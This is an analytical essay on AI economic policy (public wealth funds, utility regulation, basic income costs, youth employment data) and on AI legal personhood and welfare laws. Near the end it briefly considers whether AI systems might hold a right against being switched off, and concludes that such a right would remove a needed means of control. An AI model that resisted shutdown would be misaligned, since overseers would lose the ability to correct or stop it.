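Parts of the programme are in tension. Hughes thinks any rights workers win will speed up automation, presumably by making labour more expensive. That would make a basic income more urgent, but it weakens his promise that labour rights will give workers control. He also lists artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, among the great projects governments could support, but some of his allies would rather delay it.

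### Wood on the people who own AI

One of those allies is David Wood, a futurist on the IEET's board. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025), a set of notes on his blog, Wood compares the problem of controlling a superintelligence with the problem of controlling the few people who own AI that is nearly as capable. He reasons as follows:

1. AGI could do almost every job better than people can, so most people would have no economic value.
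2. They would then depend on the small number of people who owned the systems.
3. The owners could afford to provide for everyone, but each would fear an attack from a rival with a brief technical lead.
4. Each would therefore put their own security ahead of other people's needs.
5. The public must set limits before AGI arrives, because afterwards it will have lost its leverage.

Wood stresses that the owners need not be bad people, since their situation would push them to act this way. The fourth step is the least certain. If AI made goods very cheap, sharing them would cost the owners little, and frightened owners might want the public's support. The second step also assumes that governments can no longer tax the owners. Rich people pay taxes now because courts and police can make them, whether or not they need anyone's labour. Wood's argument therefore depends on the owners becoming stronger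 than the state or taking control of it.

Wood takes up that possibility in *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (dw2, 2026), a checklist for judging institutions. He argues that arrangements that would be very hard to reverse should face an exceptionally high burden of proof, and that this applies to states as well as companies. He wants governments to renew their sources of revenue while they still have the authority. His suggestions include wealth funds, public stakes in AI infrastructure, and taxes on monopoly profits and scarce computing power. He would also give regulators endowments so that they don't rely on the companies for money. He does not assume that any one of these would be enough.

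Wood prefers what he calls predistribution, which means spreading ownership before the profits arrive instead of taxing the winners later. This has a practical advantage if he is right about leverage, because shareholders have a legal claim that a later government would have to take away, while a welfare payment may need new support in every budget.

### How public ownership would work

A government that owns shares in an AI company can receive income from them, vote on the company's decisions, or both. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the most ambitious version of such ownership on 18 June 2026. According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest American AI companies would pay a one-time tax of half their stock. Companies with other large businesses would have to separate them from AI, so that the public received a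 stake in the AI part. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that harmed the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent of it a year would give every American a little over $1,000. The office also says that the companies would bear any losses if their value fell, and the government would not. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the dividend would still shrink for people who had come to rely on it.

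Sanders, like Hughes, bases the case for the public's share on how AI came about. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the wealth it generates must benefit humanity. This is a fair reason for sharing, but it does not justify setting the public's share at half or limiting it to Americans. If the fund's first-year payment of $350 billion went to everyone in the world, each person would get about $43.

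President Trump has also considered public stakes. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that his administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but had no legal mechanism for doing the same across the AI industry. In July, *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) described very preliminary talks about giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI. The company hoped that its rivals would hand over similar stakes, but according to Tom's Hardware, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. At OpenAI's $850 billion valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American, and a 5 per cent dividend on that would pay each of them roughly $6 a year.

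A gradual transfer could give the public a much larger share. Gardels recalls in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once suggested that companies above a certain size pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares. If the fund never sold any, other shareholders would keep 97.5 per cent of their portion each year, and the public would own about 22 per cent after ten years and half after about 27. Wood would probably consider that too slow, since he expects the public to lose its leverage once AGI arrives.

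### How a public utility would work

A utility can be privately owned while a regulator decides whom it must serve and what it may charge. American states regulate many electricity companies this way. The regulator adds up a company's costs, allows a fair return on its investment, and sets prices to cover both. If a company has $20 billion of capital and yearly costs of $10 billion, and the regulator allows an 8 per cent return on the capital, the company could collect $11.6 billion a year from its customers. In exchange for this fairly secure income, it has to supply everyone in its area.

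Under this model, AI providers would face price caps and have to serve all lawful customers, including competitors. According to IEET (2026), Hughes has also spoken of AI as a public utility alongside "universal basic compute", apparently meaning a basic allowance of computing power for every citizen. This would protect people who could not afford even a regulated price.

Price regulation suits power lines because a town needs only one set and they last for decades. AI companies compete with one another and replace their models within months, so a model could be withdrawn before a regulator had calculated a fair price for it. A guaranteed return on capital would also reward companies for building more data centres than they needed. The duty to serve is more promising, because it would stop a company from keeping its best model for itself or refusing to sell it to a rival. The duty would need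 an exception for models too dangerous to sell to everyone.

Public ownership and utility regulation would also conflict to some extent. If a government owned half of an AI company and capped its prices, people who use AI would pay less, but the company's lower profits would reduce the dividend paid to citizens.

### What OpenAI has proposed

In its May 2026 newsletter, IEET said that OpenAI was "now pushing for UBI [universal basic income] and technoprogressive policies". OpenAI's documents support only part of this. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published that April, includes a Public Wealth Fund, a shift of taxes towards capital, formal input for workers on how employers use AI, and a "Right to AI", meaning affordable access for everyone. Hughes has called for much the same. But the twenty ideas include neither a universal basic income nor the regulation of AI prices.

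The list does include emergency support. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, cash payments and more flexible unemployment benefits would begin automatically when measures of disruption crossed a threshold, and end when conditions stabilised. This would help people through a wave of redundancies, but it would not give Carrico's unhappy worker the security to quit in an ordinary year. The wealth fund would come closer to providing that security because it could pay every citizen, but the amount would depend on the fund's returns.

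Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that Altman said on 30 April 2026 that he no longer believed in a basic income as strongly as he once had. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as now preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

OpenAI has not committed itself to much either. It has not said who would finance the fund, and the stake it has discussed giving the government is a tenth of what Sanders wants. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Soribel Feliz, a former adviser on AI policy to the US Senate, told Fortune (2026) that the company deserved credit for "putting this on paper". Support for a particular tax or bill would be better evidence that OpenAI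 is pushing for these policies.

### Whether AI destroys more jobs than it creates

Employment figures do not yet support the Declaration's forecast. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 4 per cent. The sample includes only firms with records for the whole period, which probably overstates growth, but a collapse in exposed jobs would still have been easy to see.

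Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do tasks in place of people, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps them.

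About half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure is not the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. In a summary of the work, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

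Statistics Canada is more doubtful that AI has reduced youth hiring. Its study found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. That suggests the market for young workers was weak generally, though AI could still have made it worse in some occupations.

Evidence from European firms is mixed. Banque de France (2026) found in a survey of the euro area that heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tended to expect faster employment growth, though this may be because thriving firms are more willing to buy AI. Genre and Parpais report on the bank's own survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on jobs over the next three years. The French Treasury's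 *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) explains that the overall effect on jobs is hard to predict because AI can replace workers but can also make them more productive, which can lead firms to want more of them.

The forecast is therefore unproven, and current evidence supports helping people find a first job more than it supports an income for everyone. But employment figures from June 2026 cannot show what later, more capable models will do. Wood's warning signs include a sustained fall in entry-level hiring in exposed occupations, and the United States has seen something like this for more than three years. Anyone who waits for total employment to fall may find that Wood was right about leverage. Carrico's case does not depend on employment falling, because people can lack bargaining power at any level of employment.

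### What $12,000 a year would cost

A basic income of $12,000 for each of about 265 million American adults would cost $3.18 trillion a year. The federal government spends roughly $7 trillion, so its spending would rise by about 45 per cent unless it cut something else. The basic income would cost more than 240 times OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. AI revenue is growing fast, so the table is based on a much larger industry.

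| Source of money | Yearly amount | Share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI, paying out 5 per cent | $2.1 billion | Under 0.1 per cent |
| Every dollar of revenue from a $300 billion AI industry | $300 billion | 9 per cent |
| Sanders's fund, paying out 5 per cent | $350 billion | 11 per cent |

To cover the whole cost at 5 per cent, the fund would need about $64 trillion, nine times its estimated value. It might also have trouble paying even the first $1,000, because AI companies usually reinvest their money and pay no dividends. If that continued, the fund would have to sell about 5 per cent of its shares each year. After 14 years, its stake in each company would have fallen from half to about a quarter, and the public would have lost voting power as a result.

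Taxes could raise far more, and the net cost would be less than $3.18 trillion because most people would pay back part of the money in tax. If the average adult earned $60,000, an additional 20 per cent tax on all income would raise $12,000 per adult, enough to pay each adult that amount. Someone earning $60,000 would break even, someone earning $30,000 would be $6,000 better off, and someone earning $100,000 would be $8,000 worse off. This is a large redistribution, but a country could afford it if voters wanted it.

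Most people's income comes from wages, so if AI replaced many workers, the tax would bring in less just as more people needed the money. Wood and OpenAI both propose shifting taxes towards capital, which makes sense as long as owners cannot easily move their profits abroad.

Hughes's small initial income would be much cheaper. At $1,000 a year, it would cost $265 billion, which Sanders's fund could cover if it managed to pay its dividend. But $1,000 a year is too little to let anyone leave a bad job, which is what Carrico wants a basic income to do.

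### Meaningful work and full employment

People who value work for its own sake object that an income cannot replace it. Swanson and Richards call a workless future dystopian, and Pope Leo's defence of human limits suggests a similar view. Carrico can answer that a basic income doesn't abolish anyone's job. If a machine takes over a man's work, he loses it with or without a basic income, which only determines whether he is also poor. The objection is stronger against the Declaration, which treats freedom from necessary work as a goal. Some people value having others depend on them at work, and volunteering may not provide that.

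Trials can test part of this. The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Those with the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week on average, so Carrico was right that most would not stop working. But the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs, which counts against his claim about bargaining power. A permanent income for everyone might do more, because all workers could then afford to refuse a job and employers would have to compete for them.

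Hughes acknowledges that progressive economists still overwhelmingly favour full employment. Guaranteeing jobs would cost less than the basic income, because the government would pay only people who need work. Creating 8 million jobs at $50,000 each would cost $400 billion a year, about an eighth as much as the basic income. A guaranteed public job would also let people leave a bad employer.

A supporter of basic income can reply that a job guarantee does not help people who are caring for a parent or too ill to work. And if machines could do the public jobs better too, the government would be paying people to keep busy. Full employment, with training and hiring support for the young, is the better aim while employers still need most workers. A basic income becomes the better policy if AI leaves too few useful jobs. Hughes wants to pursue both, which is reasonable if the basic income starts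 small and the government has a plan for raising it quickly.

### A state that owns the models

Public ownership would give the government a reason to neglect safety. Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether a model's release was limited. Voters who received yearly dividends would too. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but his bill would pay people more the faster AI companies grew. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), Zuckerman suspects that the companies understand this, and suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable.

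The state would also gain power over its citizens. People already ask AI models for medical advice, political information and help at work. Officials who controlled the companies could press them to slant answers or report on critics. Sanders's bipartisan list of nominees offers some protection, but a determined president might find seven loyal people on it.

Supporters of public ownership can reply that private owners have the same power and are unelected. Weeks similarly warns that private schemes for sharing the gains of AI could replace democratic citizenship with "corporate dependency". These are good reasons to limit the owners' power, but handing it to officials would not remove the danger. Wood's checklist covers both cases, since he does not count human control as a safeguard when it lies "in unaccountable hands".

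A government could reduce the danger by collecting income from AI companies without voting on how they are run. Sanders's office cites the funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents, but they are better precedents for sharing wealth than for controlling companies. Norway's fund spreads oil money over small stakes in thousands of foreign firms, and Alaska's pays residents a yearly dividend. An American fund could hold non-voting shares, while a separate regulator with its own endowment decided which models were safe to release. The public would influence AI through legislation, which also applies to companies in which the public owns no shares.

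That arrangement would still give voters a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. The fund could weaken that incentive by investing across the whole economy, as OpenAI proposes for its Public Wealth Fund, so that each citizen would lose less money if AI were delayed. Parliament or Congress would also have to fix the payments by law and make them the same for everyone, because an official who could stop a critic's basic income would have more power over that person than most employers do now.

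## Legal personhood for machines and altered humans

The law treats an AI system as property, whether a company or the public owns it. That would be a grave mistake if the system had rights of its own. The disagreement Hughes described, over whether rights belong to all intelligent beings or only to human ones, also lies behind disputes about abortion and brain death.

### The capacities rule and the species rule

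Cognitive personhood is the view that rights depend on mental capacities and not on belonging to the human species. Its supporters can argue as follows:

1. Killing or enslaving someone is wrong because of what it does to a being who has experiences, wants things and expects a future.
2. Human genes play no part in this explanation. A skin cell in a dish has them, and nobody wrongs it by throwing it away.
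3. An animal or a machine could have the same capacities.
4. Beings that are alike in the way that matters should have the same basic rights.
5. So anything that has these capacities has the rights, whatever it is made of.

Bioconservatives start from human equality:

1. All human beings have the same basic rights, including newborns and people in comas.
2. Mental capacities vary, and some human beings have very few, so no capacity can be the source of rights that everyone shares.
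3. Being human does not come in degrees, and nobody loses it through illness or age.
4. So human beings have their rights because they are human.
5. Animals and machines are not human, so they do not have these rights, though people may still have duties to treat them decently.

The first four steps of the species argument show at most that being human is enough for having rights. The fifth step doesn't follow, because something else might be enough too. Religious bioconservatives support the fifth step with the belief that God made only human beings in his image, and Fukuyama tried to support it with Factor X.

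The capacities argument has a weakness in its first step, which lists several capacities that adults have together, though a machine might have only some of them. Hughes's word "intelligent" would cover a system that reasons very well but feels nothing. It is hard to see how anyone could wrong such a system, so the rule is more convincing if it requires experience as well as intelligence.

| Case | Capacities rule | Species rule |
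|---|---|---|
| A newborn baby | Has few of the capacities, so needs some further reason | Full rights |
| A chimpanzee | Some rights, perhaps more than the newborn | Decent treatment, but no human rights |
| A human with heavily altered genes or a brain implant | Full rights | Depends on who counts as human |
| An AI system that says it is suffering | Depends on whether it really is | No human rights |

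### Infants and disabled people

An adult chimpanzee can plan and solve problems that a newborn cannot. If rights depend on such capacities, the chimpanzee seems to have a better claim to life than the baby, and a person with a severe intellectual disability may have a weaker claim than other adults. The philosopher Michael Tooley accepted part of this conclusion, arguing in 1972 that newborns have no right to life. Disability activists have protested for years against similar views held by Peter Singer. They have good reason to worry, since American officials once sterilised people they judged mentally unfit.

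A supporter of the capacities rule can reply that the capacities are sufficient for rights but not necessary. A society may extend rights to human beings who lack the capacities because other people love them, because babies will develop the capacities later, or because nobody can trust officials to decide whose mind is good enough. The argument from love is the weakest, since it would give an unloved baby no rights. The argument about officials is much better, because anyone may have a stroke or develop dementia, so everyone is safer if no official may test a human being before granting rights.

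This reply protects babies in practice, but many people will feel it gives the wrong reason. They think killing a baby wrongs the baby, even if it makes nobody else less safe.

### Whether the species rule is arbitrary

Singer compares preferring one's own species to preferring one's own race, since both give weight to a biological grouping that seems irrelevant to how much a being can suffer. Thad Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill on AI personhood, invites this objection when he remarks in Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) that being able to speak would not make a donkey human. This is true, but it leaves open whether a donkey that could speak would have a moral claim on us.

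Defenders of the species rule answer that a being's status depends on its kind, and that human beings are rational by nature. On this view, a newborn will come to reason unless something prevents it, and a man with a brain injury has lost part of his nature. A chimpanzee that cannot do algebra has lost nothing. Robert George, who sat on President Bush's bioethics council, has defended a version of this view. American judges have reasoned similarly. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat a chimpanzee named Tommy as a legal person because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Babies cannot bear such duties either, but the court answered that human beings collectively can.

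This account improves on the bare species rule because it explains why the baby matters in its own right. But it doesn't explain why a capacity typical of a kind should give rights to a member who will never have it. Coming from a family of swimmers doesn't qualify a man to be a lifeguard. A defender can fairly reply that rights protect people and are not jobs to qualify for, but that reply bases rights on vulnerability instead of rational nature, and chimpanzees are vulnerable too.

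The reply also extends rights to more beings than its defenders may want. Rational aliens would have rights, and perhaps so would a kind of machine designed to reason. To exclude machines, a bioconservative has to add that a machine has no nature of its own, only the purposes its makers gave it. Many would say so, but a child whose parents selected her genes for a purpose is also partly a product of design, and they would not want to deny her rights.

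### Altered humans

A brain implant doesn't change the result under either rule, because its owner still thinks and is still human. The species rule is harder to apply to people with heavily altered genes. Utah law defines a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens" (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101*, 2026). A child who had a disease gene corrected would still belong to the species. But biologists often define a species as a population whose members can breed with one another. If a line of people became so altered that they could no longer have children with anyone outside that line, a court might have to rely on a biologist to decide whether they were persons.

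No clinic can do this today, and a legislature could avoid the problem by counting everyone with a human parent as human. Bioconservatives have a strong reason to want that amendment, because a narrow legal definition of the species could create the unequal rights that Fukuyama feared.

### A machine that says it suffers

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of complaints about pain, so a model can produce such a complaint whether or not it feels anything. Its developer can also train it to deny having feelings. Its statements are therefore poor evidence of whether it has feelings. A newborn can't describe its pain, but people have good reason to believe it feels pain because its nervous system is like theirs.

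Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, accept a version of the capacities rule but argue against personhood for AI. They hold that a being needs a unified consciousness that lasts over time to qualify, and that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all, given how they are built. They argue that even a conscious system would probably lack this kind of consciousness, because the leading systems increasingly work as swarms. If a model runs as a thousand copies that pool their results and vanish, it is unclear which of them would hold a right to life or property.

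This is a good reason to doubt that such a system could own things or vote, but a weaker reason to doubt that its suffering would matter. A minute of agony would be bad even if the being that felt it existed only for that minute, so a swarm might have a claim not to be hurt even if it had no claim to personhood.

### What state laws forbid

Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in 2022. Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Under the law, as quoted in Counsel Stack's *Personhood Status* (2026), environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The law exempts corporations and other bodies that Idaho recognised as legal persons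 before July 2022.

Since May 2024, Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) has barred courts, legislators and agencies from granting legal personhood to, or recognizing it in, AI, bodies of water, weather, plants, animals and several other things. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article, notes that the code also treats "unborn persons" as equal to born ones in their right to life. The state therefore applies the species rule quite consistently. It protects human beings before they have any mental capacities and excludes everything else whatever its capacities. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asks a Utah court to strike the law down as vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

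Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that prohibit AI personhood. The other two are probably North Dakota and Tennessee, whose laws are narrower. Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their 2023 bill and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting state statutes. Tennessee did much the same in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), "person" in the state's code no longer covers AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine.

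Ohio's bill is much broader, but it has not become law. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), would stop them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. The bill had its first committee hearing in October 2025, and the legislature's website still showed it in a House committee in spring 2026. In November, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that legislators would probably miss their December deadline. If they miss it, Claggett will have to reintroduce the bill in the new legislature.

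Similar bills have failed elsewhere. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would have declared AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law, but it died when the legislature adjourned in May 2026. The idea also has support beyond religious conservatives. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a bill planned by Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, who also wants to stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

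### Keeping the makers liable

Moral status means that a being matters for its own sake, so people can wrong it. Legal personhood means that the law lets something hold rights or duties, so it can, for example, own property or be sued. Things often have one without the other. Companies, ships and cities can be legal persons, though a ship has no feelings. A dog has feelings but is not a legal person, yet cruelty laws protect it, and its owner pays if it bites someone.

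A person can think that an AI system might suffer and still refuse to make it a legal person. Suppose a firm sets up an AI trading agent as a separate legal person with $10,000 of its own, and the agent causes $2 million of damage. The victims recover only $10,000 if they can sue only the agent, but they can sue the firm if the agent is its property. Claggett had this in mind when he told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, argued in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) both that rights come from the Creator and that nobody should use AI to avoid accountability.

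Banning AI personhood would not solve the whole problem, because firms can already limit their losses by setting up a subsidiary with little money. Delaware, where many American companies register, may make the problem harder to solve. The state is considering a new type of company that an AI agent would run. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, reports that such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, under the supervision of regulators. In October James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about the plan. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, still described it as a proposal in mid-November.

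Delaware's plan would give an AI agent much of the legal power of a person without anyone deciding whether it can feel. The plan would also test Idaho's law, which protects only the kinds of business that Idaho recognised before July 2022. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who wants Idaho to repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal personhood of companies that AI runs. Hoel and Aguirre, by contrast, fear that companies run only by machines would be a step towards people losing control, and they want a human in charge of every AI system.

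A legislature that cares only about liability can make firms liable for injuries, or require AI-run companies to carry insurance, without taking a view on machine consciousness. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill, in committee since October, that would treat chatbots as consumer products. Providers would have to pay for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. Ohio's declaration that AI is nonsentient does not increase the liability of the firms that make it.

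### What companies and researchers say about AI welfare

Anthropic takes the possibility of AI welfare more seriously than most companies. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) quotes the company describing its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". In April 2026 Anthropic researchers reported finding structures inside a model that resemble emotions and affect its behavior, but cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. The company had already let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users in August 2025, partly as a precaution. That same month Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that companies should not build AI that seems conscious. In his encyclical, Pope Leo denies that AI has experiences at all.

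Companies have interests on both sides of the question of whether their models have moral status. A company that claims its model has moral status may hope to resist regulation or shift blame onto the software. But if the claim were true, the company would lose a great deal, because it could no longer freely sell, copy and delete the model. A company's statements are therefore not good evidence about what its model feels.

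In a survey cited by The Regulatory Review, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Tony Rost, who wrote the article, thinks these estimates do not justify precautionary laws. That seems too relaxed, since people insure their houses against fire, which is far less likely. The better reason to discount the figure is that expertise in building AI is not expertise in consciousness. Rost also states that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

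### If nobody can settle the question

Someone who accepts the capacities rule has to act on a probability. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain model can suffer, and a company runs a million copies, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them can suffer and a 99 per cent chance that none can. That is enough to justify minor precautions, such as letting a model leave an abusive conversation, but not a right against being switched off, which would take away a means of control that people may badly need. Giving models the vote would be worse still, because whoever owned the most chips could run the most voters.

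The surest way to respect the capacities rule is to avoid building machines that may or may not have feelings. Hoel and Aguirre recommend "qualiaphobic" neural networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Most Americans in the Sentience Institute's surveys would go further and ban sentient AI. Both proposals require a way to tell which designs could be conscious, and researchers do not agree on one.

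Under the species rule, a machine has no human rights whatever scientists discover, so a legislature can deny it personhood without waiting for their findings. But the rule doesn't settle whether people have a duty not to be cruel to machines. A bioconservative who supports punishing people for torturing dogs has to care whether a machine can feel pain, and legislators cannot settle that question by declaring machines nonsentient.

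Rost suggests that laws against AI personhood should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies should trigger a review. He overstates the problem by writing that the present laws close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal them. His proposal would still be an improvement, because legislators seldom return to an old law unless they have to. It would suit a ban on legal personhood meant to keep makers liable. Legislators should leave statements about what machines can feel out of the law.
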